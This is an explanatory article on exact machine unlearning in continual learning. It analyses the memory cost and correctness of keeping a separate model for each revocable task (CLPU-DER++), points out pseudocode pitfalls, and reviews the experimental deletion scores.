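# Storing extra models so that a continual learner can forget exactly: what it costs in memory

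## What does it mean for a continual learner to forget exactly, and what counts as memory?

In continual learning, a branch of machine learning, one model learns several tasks one after another. When it starts a new task, it generally loses access to the data from earlier ones. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) gives two reasons for this: the old data take up storage, and privacy constraints may rule out keeping them. In ordinary training, by contrast, all the examples are available together, and the algorithm can go over them repeatedly.

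Training a neural network on new data changes the same weights that held its old skills, so its performance on old tasks can drop sharply. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it going back to 1989, and most research on continual learning tries to prevent it. Some methods penalise changes to the weights. Others keep a replay buffer, a small store of past examples (sometimes with the model's outputs on them) that the learner rehearses while it trains on the new task. Both kinds of learner are fixed-size, meaning the network doesn't grow as tasks arrive. A third family of methods adds new parts to the network as tasks come in.

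*Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) gives an example of a user who wants a learner to forget. A person undergoing medical treatment teaches a household robot to help with it. After recovering, the person is expecting a visit from a friend and wants the robot to show no sign of the treatment, but to keep everything unrelated that it learned before, during or after the illness. A task that the user may later ask the learner to forget is called revocable. A task is permanent once the learner has merged it into its main model and can no longer forget it exactly.

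### Why accidental forgetting is not deletion

Networks readily forget old material when they are trained on something new, but Liu and colleagues give two reasons why the owner can't rely on this to delete the treatment. First, the owner wants the treatment gone at once, and further training removes it only gradually. Second, nobody should be able to retrieve anything about the treatment afterwards, or even detect that the robot once learned it.

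The second objection is serious, because a model can fail at a task whose content it still holds. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all of them right, and even a model taken from the end of training on the new people reached 96%. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so those answers must still have been in the weights.

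A network can sometimes recover forgotten facts without being retrained on any of them. Palit and colleagues trained a network on two sets of facts and then on new facts that resembled only one of the two. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though none of its facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. A deletion check would have passed when recall was lowest but failed somewhat later, once recall had partly recovered.

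The erosion at the end is real, so accidental forgetting does destroy something, but how much is disputed. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a network's internal representations barely suffer, and a later study that challenged it. The later study tested how well a simple classifier could read the old task from those representations before and after new training. For the robot's owner, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because neither side offers a guarantee about any particular memory.

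Even when a model has really lost a skill, individual training examples can leave traces. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured these traces with membership inference, an attack that tries to infer whether a given example was in the training set. They inserted the same batch of images ten times while training an image classifier, then continued with ordinary data. The attack's precision took ten more passes over the data, roughly 50,000 training steps, to fall to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. They studied a single task rather than a sequence, and found that standard image, speech and language models do forget in time. But they also constructed cases in which forgetting never happens. In one, a single outlier pushes a clustering algorithm into a solution it never leaves, whatever data arrive later. In another,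 an attacker who knows the training data and their exact order can replay the whole run with and without the example, and so can always tell the two apart.

### The definition of exact unlearning

What the owner wants is a robot that might just as well never have learned the task. To make this precise, write $A$ for the learning algorithm, $D$ for the training data, $D_f$ for the part to forget and $D_r$ for the retained data, that is, everything in $D$ except $D_f$. Training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of examples), so $A(D)$ stands for a probability distribution over models rather than for one model. An unlearning algorithm $R$ takes the trained model and the request and returns a new model. It achieves exact unlearning if, for every $D$ and every $D_f$,

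$$R(D, A(D), D_f) =_d A(D_r),$$

where $=_d$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, gave an early version of this for single data points, and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still uses the same equality.

*Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein, 2025) extends the definition to whole tasks. If a learner has trained on tasks 1, 2 and 3 and the user withdraws task 2, the resulting model must follow the same distribution as one that learned only task 1 and then task 3. This is hard because the learner began task 3 from weights that task 2 had already changed, so whatever it learned later may also depend on task 2.

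Nobody can confirm the equality by inspecting one finished model, because it concerns the distribution from which the model came. The assurance has to come from how the algorithm works, and it also depends on what an observer can see. Liu and colleagues state the definition for an observer who reads the weights, roughly like the robot's technician, and then give a weaker version for one who sees only the model's answers, roughly like a visiting friend.

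Ginart and colleagues let the "model" include any extra data that the algorithm keeps to help with later deletions. On that reading, the equality must also cover the extra data, so a learner does not qualify if it removes a deleted example's influence from its network but keeps the example in its replay buffer. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) pairs their definition with history-independent data structures, whose stored form depends only on their current contents, not on past insertions and deletions. The guarantee from Hu and colleagues covers only the model that the operator publishes, and the algorithm behind it may use the full history of deletion requests.

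A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same model, such as a network with all weights at zero, unlearns exactly but is useless. Retraining it without the data to be forgotten gives the zero network, and so does doing nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that exactness means little unless the model also performs well on the retained data. An unlearner can have the same problem, since it could return one fixed distribution whatever its inputs. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) add a separate condition that, given an empty deletion request, the unlearner must return something close to the model it received.

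The other case is a model that fails on the deleted task. *Learning with Selective Forgetting* (2021) aims for this failure, and defines success as assigning every input from a deleted class to a wrong class. Its method blends a random colour pattern into the training images of each class and later rehearses only the patterns of the classes to keep, so that the model loses the deleted classes through catastrophic forgetting. The definition is reasonable for the paper's example, a face recognition gate at an office entrance that doesn't need to recognise staff who have moved to another department.

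Making a model always wrong on a task does not hide that it once learned the task. If the task has ten classes, a model that never learned it and guesses at random is right about one time in ten. Such a model would get fifty test images all wrong only about once in 200 attempts, so a run of fifty errors is good evidence that somebody tampered with the model.

Random answers can also reveal that a task was deleted. Liu and colleagues point out that a learner may have kept another task that helps with the deleted one, in which case a model that never saw the deleted task would do better than chance on it. If a robot handles every box in the house but is helpless with the medicine box, the friend can infer that something was deleted. After deletion, the robot should behave as if it had never been taught about the medicine box, which may well mean doing a passable job.

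Low accuracy also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers that had unlearned altered pictures of one class, and measured how far small changes to the weights could bring that class back. Models treated with gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the data to forget, behaved very differently under this attack from models retrained without the data. Exact unlearning avoids this difference because it produces the retrained model that serves as the standard.

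Approximate unlearning loosens the equality. For every set $S$ of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[R(D, A(D), D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_r) \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. With both numbers at zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning again. Researchers call a method certified when they can prove such a bound for it.

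### Why retraining is not available

Ginart and colleagues note that every learning algorithm has one exact unlearner already, which is to discard the model and train again on the retained data. In ordinary machine learning, retraining a large model for each request takes too much time and electricity, and much of the research on unlearning looks for methods that need less.

A continual learner has a more basic problem, because it no longer has the data from the tasks it should remember. To retrain the robot without the treatment lessons, the owner would need recordings of every other lesson it ever had. Özdenizci and colleagues rule out sharding, a common shortcut, for the same reason. Sharding divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion affects only one model, but retraining that model still requires the rest of its shard.

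The retrained model is still the standard for comparison even when nobody can produce it. Experimenters in the lab still have all the data, so they can train that model and measure how far the learner is from it. The owner at home can't do this and has to rely on something the learner saved before the request to forget.

### What counts as memory

The owner could keep every recording. That would make retraining possible again, but the archive would grow with every lesson and hold exactly the kind of material that privacy constraints were meant to limit. Other schemes store something smaller. Radić and colleagues list what an unlearner might have besides the trained model: retained data, training logs, checkpoints, gradients and auxiliary statistics. A fair comparison between schemes has to count all of these, along with the models. Memory use therefore includes everything the learner keeps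 between requests for later learning or deletion, but not the working memory it frees after each training run.

| Item | What it holds | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | The network for the permanent tasks | Nothing, in a fixed-size learner |
| Auxiliary models | Extra full or partial models that make a task deletable | Tasks that are still revocable |
| Checkpoints | Saved states from which training can resume | Training steps, or tasks if the learner saves only between tasks |
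| Replay buffer | A few past examples, sometimes with model outputs | Tasks, if each has its own quota; nothing, under a fixed total |
| Logs | Records of batches, random seeds, gradients or user requests | Training steps or requests |
| Statistics | Sums and matrices computed from the data | Nothing, for one running total; tasks, for a separate set per task |
| Raw data | Complete training examples | Examples |
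| Tickets | Small pieces of information that contributors present again to request deletion | Examples, though the contributors hold them |

The auxiliary models are the most visible use of memory. Liu and colleagues keep one full extra network for each revocable task and delete it on request. Özdenizci and colleagues object that this requires too much memory as tasks accumulate, especially if users may withdraw any task at any time. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists storage and computing overhead among the reasons why the sharded version, which keeps one model per portion of the data, scales badly when learning and deletion continue over a long period.

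Extra models can take far more memory than stored examples. A network with one billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes, so ten open revocable tasks with a full copy each add 20 gigabytes. A buffer of 500 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, takes about 1.5 megabytes. For large networks and small examples, the number of extra models determines nearly all of the memory used, and a scheme that replaces models with stored examples can use far less. With a small network and long video recordings, the examples could take more memory than the models.

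The memory used by checkpoints can grow even when no new task arrives. Ginart and colleagues' quantized version of k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into $k$ clusters, saves its state at every iteration so that it can later check whether deleting a point would have changed the outcome. With $t$ iterations and data of dimension $d$, the extra memory is proportional to $k \times t \times d$.

At the other extreme, a learner stores statistics about its data. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) studies a large pretrained network that stays frozen while only a simple linear model on top of it learns. The linear model's solution depends on the data only through sums, so the learner can subtract a withdrawn contribution. These sums take the same space for a thousand examples as for a million.

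Some of these items can reveal information about a deleted task. If a replay buffer stores the model's outputs on task 3, and the model had already learned task 2 by then, those outputs may carry traces of task 2 even after its examples are deleted. A log entry that reads "task 2 deleted" is worse, because it directly records that the task existed. Liu and colleagues keep a small dictionary of the tasks that the learner currently knows, and remove a task's entry when the user withdraws it instead of marking it as forgotten.

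## How does a separate model for each revocable task make forgetting exact?

Liu and colleagues make a task deletable by keeping it out of the main model. When the user marks a task as revocable, the learner copies its main model, trains only the copy on the task and stores that copy separately. If the user withdraws the task, the learner deletes the copy. The main model doesn't have to change, because training on the task never altered its weights.

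### The three instructions

The method is a first solution to the problem Liu and colleagues call continual learning and private unlearning (CLPU). A user sends the learner a series of requests, each a triple $(I, D, \rho)$, where $I$ identifies a task, $D$ is its training data and $\rho$ is one of three instructions. With "remember" (R), the user asks the learner to keep the task permanently. With "learn temporarily" (T), the user asks it to learn the task but stay ready to forget it. With "forget" (F), the user withdraws a task that was learned temporarily. The user may also send an R after a T to make the revocable task permanent. These follow-up requests come without data, so the learner must carry them out using what it saved.

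When the learner takes on a task, it should do as well as it can on that task without raising its expected error on any task it already knows. When it forgets a task, it must meet the definition of exact unlearning. The method fully meets the standard for forgetting but only roughly meets the one for learning, because it loses a little accuracy on old tasks.

The robot's owner therefore has to decide before the first lesson whether the treatment should be revocable. That's easy here because the privacy problem with a medical treatment is obvious in advance. But Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, expect that some tasks may need unlearning because of safety or privacy concerns that arise later. A user who can't predict which ones can mark every task as T, but then has to store a separate model for each.

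### What the learner does with each instruction

The full name of the method is CLPU-DER++, because the main model learns with Dark Experience Replay++ (DER++), which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. In DER++, the replay buffer holds old examples, their correct labels and the logits that the network gave them at the time. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. While it trains on a new task, the network minimises

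$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\,\|z - h_\theta(x)\|^2 + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\,\ell(y, f_\theta(x)),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $x$ is an old example from the buffer, $y$ is its label and $z$ its stored logits. The network's current logits are $h_\theta(x)$ and its current probabilities $f_\theta(x)$. The $\alpha$ term pulls the network towards its old answers, including how it scored the wrong classes, and the $\beta$ term pulls it towards the correct label. Buzzega and colleagues report stable results with both set to 0.5. The pseudocode for CLPU-DER++ prints only the term that matches old outputs, which makes it the simpler method DER. The difference can affect accuracy, but it has no bearing on whether deletion is exact.

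Write $\theta$ for the weights of the main model, $P$ for the set of permanent tasks and $B_i$ for the buffer of task $i$. When the user asks the learner to remember a new task, it starts from the current $\theta$ and takes a fixed number of gradient steps to reduce

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(x,y,f_\theta) \;+\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{(x',h')\in B_i} \ell_{\text{mse}}(x',h',f_\theta).$$

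The left-hand term is the average loss on the new data. The right-hand term is the average squared difference between the model's current outputs on old examples and the outputs $h'$ stored in the buffers. Afterwards, the learner draws a few examples at random from $D$ and stores them, with the model's outputs, as the new task's buffer.

When the user asks it to learn a task temporarily, the learner copies $\theta$ into a new network $\hat\theta$, the auxiliary model for this task, and trains it on $D$. Starting from the main model lets the auxiliary model build on the permanent tasks, and Liu and colleagues found that this works better than starting from random weights. The learner also stores a buffer for the task. The outputs in this buffer must come from the auxiliary model to be useful later, but the printed pseudocode appears to take them from the main model, which has never seen the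 task.

The buffer comes into use if the user decides to keep the task. The learner then has to move what the copy knows into the main model without the original data. It does this by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. For task $k$, the main model takes gradient steps to reduce

$$\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{(x,h)\in B_k} \ell_{\text{mse}}(x,h,f_\theta) \;+\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{(x',h')\in B_i} \ell_{\text{mse}}(x',h',f_\theta),$$

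and then the learner deletes the copy. The main model sees only the handful of examples in $B_k$, so it may end up somewhat worse at the task than the copy was. Liu and colleagues blame this step for the small gap in accuracy between their method and ordinary DER++.

Forgetting a task needs no training. The learner deletes the task's copy of the network, its buffer of stored examples and its dictionary entry. The pseudocode leaves out the step of deleting the buffer, which appears only in the explanation that follows. A programmer who worked from the pseudocode alone would leave examples of the treatment lessons on the robot's disk.

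### Why deleting the copy is enough

Liu and colleagues explain that forgetting is exact because deletion removes the auxiliary model and its buffer, and the main model's weights do not depend on either.

We can compare two learners that receive the same requests, except that the second receives none about task $k$. The first learns task $k$ temporarily and later has to forget it. Both use the same random numbers for every request they share, so they are identical until task $k$ arrives. To learn task $k$, the first learner reads its main model but writes only to a new copy and a new buffer, so everything else in its memory still matches the second learner's.

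Every later change to the main model has the form

$$\theta_{t} = F\big(\theta_{t-1},\ \{B_i\}_{i\in P},\ X_t,\ \omega_t\big),$$

where $X_t$ is the material for the task in the current request (fresh data for a new task, or a buffer for a task that becomes permanent) and $\omega_t$ stands for the random numbers. Neither the copy for task $k$ nor its buffer appears on the right-hand side. New copies also depend only on the main model, their own data and random numbers. The two learners therefore stay equal in everything except task $k$'s copy, buffer and dictionary entry. Once the first learner deletes these three items, the two are identical down to the last weight.

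This holds for any choice of random numbers, so the two learners have the same distribution, as exact unlearning requires. If the user withdraws several tasks, the same argument applies to each in turn. Besides the main model, the remaining copies and buffers also match, so the robot's technician could read everything the learner stores and find no trace of the treatment.

The proof depends on details that are easy to get wrong in practice, such as the layout of the replay buffer. Buzzega and colleagues use a single buffer of fixed size and fill it by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. Suppose a permanent task with 10,000 examples has filled a buffer with 500 places. If a revocable task then brings another 10,000, examples from it replace about half of the stored ones. Deleting the revocable examples afterwards leaves around 250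 places empty, and any rehearsal in the meantime used different examples than it would have without the revocable task. CLPU-DER++ avoids this by giving each task its own buffer. Its total buffer memory therefore grows with the number of tasks, whereas Buzzega and colleagues consider bounded memory throughout training a requirement for practical continual learning.

Random numbers can also leave a trace of a forgotten task. A computer normally takes them from a generator whose seed fixes the sequence, and training on a revocable task uses up part of that sequence. Anyone who knew the seed could tell that something had happened between two permanent tasks. Using a fresh seed for every request prevents this. Task names can also reveal a deletion, since a dictionary with entries 1, 3 and 4 suggests that there was once a task 2.

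Finally, the proof treats the list of requests as fixed in advance. Suppose instead that the owner withdraws a task because its copy turned out badly. The copy began as the main model, so the owner's decision depends a little on the main model's weights. Main models that produce bad copies will therefore be more common than usual among learners that receive this request. The deleted data still had no effect on the main model's weights, but the distributions no longer match exactly if we account for the owner's reason.

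### Which buffers may the learner rehearse?

The most important condition is that the main model never rehearses the buffer of a revocable task. The paper's text and pseudocode differ on this point. The objectives above sum over the permanent tasks $P$, following the text, which describes rehearsing the "previously fully remembered tasks" when a task becomes permanent. The pseudocode instead sums over the dictionary of all tasks that the learner currently knows, including the temporary ones.

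Suppose a learner running the printed version has task 1 as a permanent task and tasks 2 and 3 as revocable ones, and the user asks it to remember task 4. While the main model learns task 4, it also rehearses the buffers of tasks 1, 2 and 3. If task 2's buffer holds the copy's outputs, this rehearsal trains the main model to imitate the copy on task 2. The owner can delete the copy afterwards, but the main model will already have learned some of the treatment lessons, and nothing in the learner's memory can remove them.

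If the buffer holds the main model's own outputs, as the pseudocode appears to specify, the main model doesn't learn the right answers to task 2. But its weights still depend on task 2's examples, because those examples affect the gradient steps, so deletion is inexact. A casual user would probably never notice the difference, though a technician might.

The printed pseudocode also lets one revocable task's data influence another task's copy. When the learner trains the copy for task 3, it rehearses task 2's buffer, so deleting task 2 would leave traces in task 3's copy even if the main model had none. The procedure described in the text avoids this by training the copy directly on the new task's data. Rehearsing permanent tasks in a copy would be harmless.

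The rehearsal term is an average, and both its sum and its divisor must include only permanent tasks. Skipping the revocable buffers corrects the sum, but the pseudocode still divides by the number of tasks in the dictionary. With one permanent and two revocable tasks, the permanent task's rehearsal loss is multiplied by one third. If task 2 had never existed, it would have been multiplied by one half. The main model would therefore end up with different parameters, even though it was never trained on an example from task 2.

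Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that their experiments followed the text. After deletion, their learner's answers on the deleted tasks differed from those of learners that had never seen these tasks about as much as those learners' answers differed from one another. A main model that had learned to imitate the deleted copies would probably have failed this test. But the test compares only answers, so it could miss the subtler leaks through the weights. Anyone who wants to rely on the guarantee should check in the public code which buffers enter the rehearsal sum and what the sum is divided by.

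Even a correct implementation can't undo making a task permanent, because distillation changes the main model's weights and every later permanent task starts from those weights. If the owner makes the treatment task permanent and regrets it a month later, there is no separate model left to delete.

### Why the copies can't build on each other

Keeping revocable tasks apart can slow learning. A robot that has learned to sort its owner's pills could probably learn to reorder them from the pharmacy more quickly if it started from the pill-sorting copy. But the reordering copy would then depend on the pill-sorting lessons, and deleting those lessons exactly would require a version of the reordering copy that was never trained on them.

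The learner could prepare that version in advance, but only while the reordering data were still available. It would therefore train two models on reordering, one that starts from the pill-sorting model and one that doesn't. When a third revocable task arrives, the learner already has four models, which cover both earlier tasks, only the first, only the second, or neither. It has to train a copy of each on the third task and keep the four originals in case the user withdraws that task, for a total of eight models.

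In general, each new revocable task doubles the number of models. After $K$ such tasks, the learner holds one model for every subset of the tasks that might remain, which makes

$$\sum_{j=0}^{K}\binom{K}{j} = 2^K$$

models, including the one that has learned none of them. Isolated copies need only $K$, plus the main model. For ten revocable tasks the comparison is 1,024 models against 11. With the 2-gigabyte network from the previous section, this means about 2 terabytes against 22 gigabytes. For twenty tasks it is about 2 petabytes against 42 gigabytes. Training time grows just as badly, because the learner has to train 512 different models on the tenth task alone.

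The number of models falls again as the user makes decisions. If the user withdraws a task, the learner can discard the half of the models that include it. If the user makes a task permanent, the learner can discard the half that don't. So the exponent includes only the tasks the user hasn't yet decided on.

This count applies to a learner that trains on its tasks in sequence and keeps a finished model ready for every outcome. It shows why sequential training and exact deletion are hard to combine when the old data are gone. It doesn't prove that exact forgetting with full sharing needs exponential memory, because a learner that stored all of the old data could retrain instead.

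The number of training sequences can also grow very quickly when the data remain available. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers a model that learns from $L$ slices of a dataset in sequence. Covering every possible order of the slices takes $L!$ training sequences, which is 6 for three slices and 120 for five. For a limited budget, the paper proposes using only the $L$ rotations of a single order, so that no slice appears twice in the same position. Developers can also choose the sequences based on which slices they expect to attract more deletion requests, such as data from younger users. A continual learner can't choose its sequences this way, because the user determines the order of the tasks.

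Isolation reduces the number of models from $2^K$ to $K+1$ by giving up transfer between revocable tasks. A copy can use what the main model had learned when it was copied, but nothing learned from other open tasks. The main model can't use what was learned from an open task until the user makes that task permanent. How much this hurts performance depends on how related the tasks are. The robot's owner loses little if the revocable tasks are pill sorting and a surprise party, and probably more if they are ten parts of the same treatment.

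### Counting the models

Liu and colleagues test their method on a sequence of eight requests about five tasks. Counting the models after each request shows how storage rises and falls.

| Request | Tasks in the main model | Tasks with a copy | Buffers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remember task 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Learn task 2 temporarily | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Learn task 3 temporarily | 1 | 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
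| 4. Remember task 4 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5. Remember task 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Forget task 2 | 1, 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Learn task 5 temporarily | 1, 4 | 3, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8. Forget task 5 | 1, 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The fifth request asks the learner to remember task 1, which has been permanent since the first request, so there is no copy to merge and the count stays at three. The printed sequence never turns a revocable task into a permanent one, although the paper attributes part of its results to the accuracy lost in that step. Perhaps the first request should have been temporary. In that case the counts would be 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 2, with a peak of four models instead of three.

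For the sequence as printed, a learner that trained an independent model for every task would hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3 models after the successive requests. CLPU-DER++ holds one fewer from the fourth request onwards, because tasks 1 and 4 share the main model. An ordinary DER++ learner would hold one model throughout, but it couldn't forget exactly.

Let $M$ be the size of one model and $q$ the number of outstanding revocable tasks, meaning those that the user has neither withdrawn nor made permanent. If the buffer for task $i$ holds $b_i$ examples of $s_i$ bytes each, stored outputs included, then the space cost is

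$$(1+q)\,M + \sum_{i} b_i s_i,$$

where the sum runs over every task that the learner currently knows. The dictionary adds a few bytes. Permanent tasks cost only their buffers, so a learner could acquire hundreds of them while storing a single network. What drives up the cost is the number of tasks open at once, and the operator has to provide enough storage for the peak.

As in the previous section's example, the models usually take up most of this total. Buzzega and colleagues used ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million weights, for the CIFAR-10 dataset of small colour pictures. At four bytes per weight, one network takes up about 45 megabytes, so the table's peak of three models would need roughly 135 megabytes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this memory use, and note that storing a full extra model for each temporary task matters most for large modern networks. They suggest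 looking for approximate versions that save fewer models.

Copies not in use can sit on a cheap disk, but whenever a question about a revocable task comes in, the learner has to know which task it belongs to and load the right copy. With enough tasks, disk space also becomes a problem. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) considers hundreds to thousands of tasks, each of which may be one client or one document, and warns that keeping a separate model for each can become prohibitively expensive. A thousand open tasks with the 2-gigabyte model would take up 2 terabytes.

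Özdenizci and colleagues consider the case where every task stays revocable. The main model is then never trained, so every copy starts from the same untrained weights. In effect, CLPU-DER++ trains an independent model for each task, and learning one task can't improve performance on another.

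## How do these learners compare with fixed-size ones in experiments?

Liu and colleagues tested CLPU-DER++ on four sets of image tasks. Two use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One of these makes new tasks by rotating the digits, and the other by shuffling their pixels. The remaining two sets split CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 into five tasks each, with 2 classes per task for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100. The researchers ran every learner through the eight requests from the previous section, with ten passes over the data for each task, and repeated the whole sequence five times.

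The fixed-size learners differ in how they protect old tasks. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the previous version of the network and trains the new one to give similar outputs. Experience replay (ER) trains again on stored examples with their labels, and DER++ also trains on the network's old outputs. Learning with Selective Forgetting (LSF) is the colour-pattern method from the first section. Liu and colleagues added two extremes: a single network with no protection and a separate network for every task.

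Of the fixed-size learners, only LSF was designed for deletion. To adapt ER and DER++, Liu and colleagues removed the deleted task's buffer, trained for ten more passes on the remaining buffers, and had the network give uniform answers on the deleted task. As the first section explained, uniform answers can reveal a deletion, so some of the poor scores below may come from this choice rather than from DER++ itself.

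### How the scores work

After all eight requests, only tasks 1, 3 and 4 remain. Accuracy is the average over these three tasks, and forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on them since the learner first learned each one.

Two further scores measure whether a deletion affects the model's predictions. For each method, Liu and colleagues trained five models on the full list of requests and five reference models on a shortened list without the deleted tasks. They ran both groups on the deleted tasks' test images and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' predictions, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities. The in-group distances, taken between the ten pairs of reference models, show how much models differ by chance. Pairing each model trained on the full list with each reference model gives 25 across-group distances.

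For DER++ on Split-CIFAR100, the in-group distances average 0.31 and the across-group distances 0.70. The first score, the JS-ratio, is the gap between the averages relative to the in-group average:

$$\frac{|0.70-0.31|}{0.31} \approx 1.26.$$

Liu and colleagues report 1.24, presumably because they used unrounded distances. An exact method should score close to zero. The second score, the in-range rate, is the share of across-group distances that don't exceed the largest in-group distance. For DER++ it is 0 out of 25.

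Even an exact method won't always reach a rate of 1. If all the distances were independent draws from the same distribution, a new one would exceed the largest of ten earlier ones about once in eleven times, so an exact method should have a rate around 0.91. With 25 distances, each one changes the rate by 0.04, so rates of 0.92 and 1.00 differ by only two pairs of models.

Some of the published distances are above 1, the maximum for the standard Jensen-Shannon measure. Perhaps the code leaves out a factor of one half. If so, the comparison between methods would still hold, because a constant factor cancels in the ratio and doesn't affect the in-range rate.

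### What exact deletion cost in accuracy

The results on Split-CIFAR100 show the trade most clearly:

| Learner | Accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | In-group distance | Across-group distance | JS-ratio | In-range rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per task | 63.86 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| CLPU-DER++ | 63.90 | 3.90 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| CLPU-DER++, copies start from random weights | 61.51 | 3.46 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
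| DER++ | 66.66 | 2.84 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.24 | 0.00 |
| ER | 61.66 | 7.69 | 0.51 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| LwF | 61.25 | 8.60 | 0.39 | 1.06 | 1.71 | 0.00 |
| EWC | 45.39 | 20.08 | 0.63 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| No protection | 44.34 | 24.36 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| LSF | 37.92 | 26.88 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

CLPU-DER++ is 2.76 points less accurate than DER++ on Split-CIFAR100, and its answers on the deleted tasks look like those of a model that never learned them. The gap is smaller on the other benchmarks, at 0.40 points on shuffled digits, 0.57 on rotated digits and 1.14 on Split-CIFAR10. Liu and colleagues call their method a close second to DER++. Among the learners that share a network, though, it ranks second on Split-CIFAR100 and third on the other three benchmarks. On those three, it is also a few tenths of a point behind EWC on shuffled digits, LwF on rotated digits and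 ER on Split-CIFAR10.

Separate networks also delete exactly, and they are more accurate than CLPU-DER++ on shuffled digits (95.59% against 93.48%) and Split-CIFAR10 (91.84% against 90.12%), slightly more accurate on rotated digits, and level with it on Split-CIFAR100. In these experiments, the shared main model saves one network and does not improve accuracy, but it has little chance to save more because the sequence has only two permanent tasks.

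Liu and colleagues attribute the loss relative to DER++ to distillation, the step that makes a revocable task permanent. The forgetting column is consistent with this. Task 3 should lose nothing because it keeps an untouched copy, so the average loss of 3.90 points over three tasks comes from tasks 1 and 4, which together lose about 11.7 points.

Two other causes could contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate them. DER++ trains one network on all five tasks, so training on tasks 2 and 5 may have improved its image features before those tasks were deleted. DER++ also rehearses the remaining tasks for ten extra passes after each deletion, while CLPU-DER++ deletes a copy without further training. A version of DER++ without these extra passes would have made the comparison cleaner.

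Copies that start from the main model do better than copies that start from random weights. On Split-CIFAR100, random starts lower average accuracy by 2.39 points. Only task 3 still has a copy when Liu and colleagues measure accuracy, so if the main model was equally good in both versions, the whole difference comes from that task, where it is about 7 points. On the other benchmarks, the average falls by only 0.22 to 0.68 points. The main model's features probably help most on Split-CIFAR100 because each task has twenty classes and limited data.

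Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) tested CLPU-DER++ again in *Learning with Unlearning*, deleting a single class instead of whole tasks. They trained a ResNet-18 on five CIFAR-100 tasks and deleted one class of the first task after the third task. CLPU-DER++ reached 65.81% accuracy, compared with 71.75% for a learner that never saw the class, and 0% on the deleted class. It stored 600 images and an extra copy of the network, and it required knowing in advance which class would be deleted. The paper's own method works without that knowledge, but its deletion is approximate. In a longer run with twenty tasks and three deletions, CLPU-DER++ again ended with 0% accuracy on every deleted class.

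### Where the deletion scores mislead

On Split-CIFAR10, some methods that don't delete exactly look fairly good. EWC has an in-range rate of 0.76, DER++ 0.60 and LSF 0.48. The tasks have only two classes, so models have less room to disagree. The rate also depends on the single largest of ten in-group distances, so one unusual pair of reference models can raise it. The across-group distances for DER++ average more than twice the in-group ones, yet 15 of the 25 count as in range. More training runs would make this worse, because the largest of 190 distances tends to be larger than the largest of ten.

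Another weakness of the JS-ratio is that it favors erratic learners. On Split-CIFAR100, LSF's answers after deletion are further from the reference than DER++'s (1.09 versus 0.70), but its ratio is less than half as large. LSF's reference models differ so much from one another that a large distance looks normal. LSF is also less accurate than the network with no protection, so its low ratio is hardly evidence that it works well.

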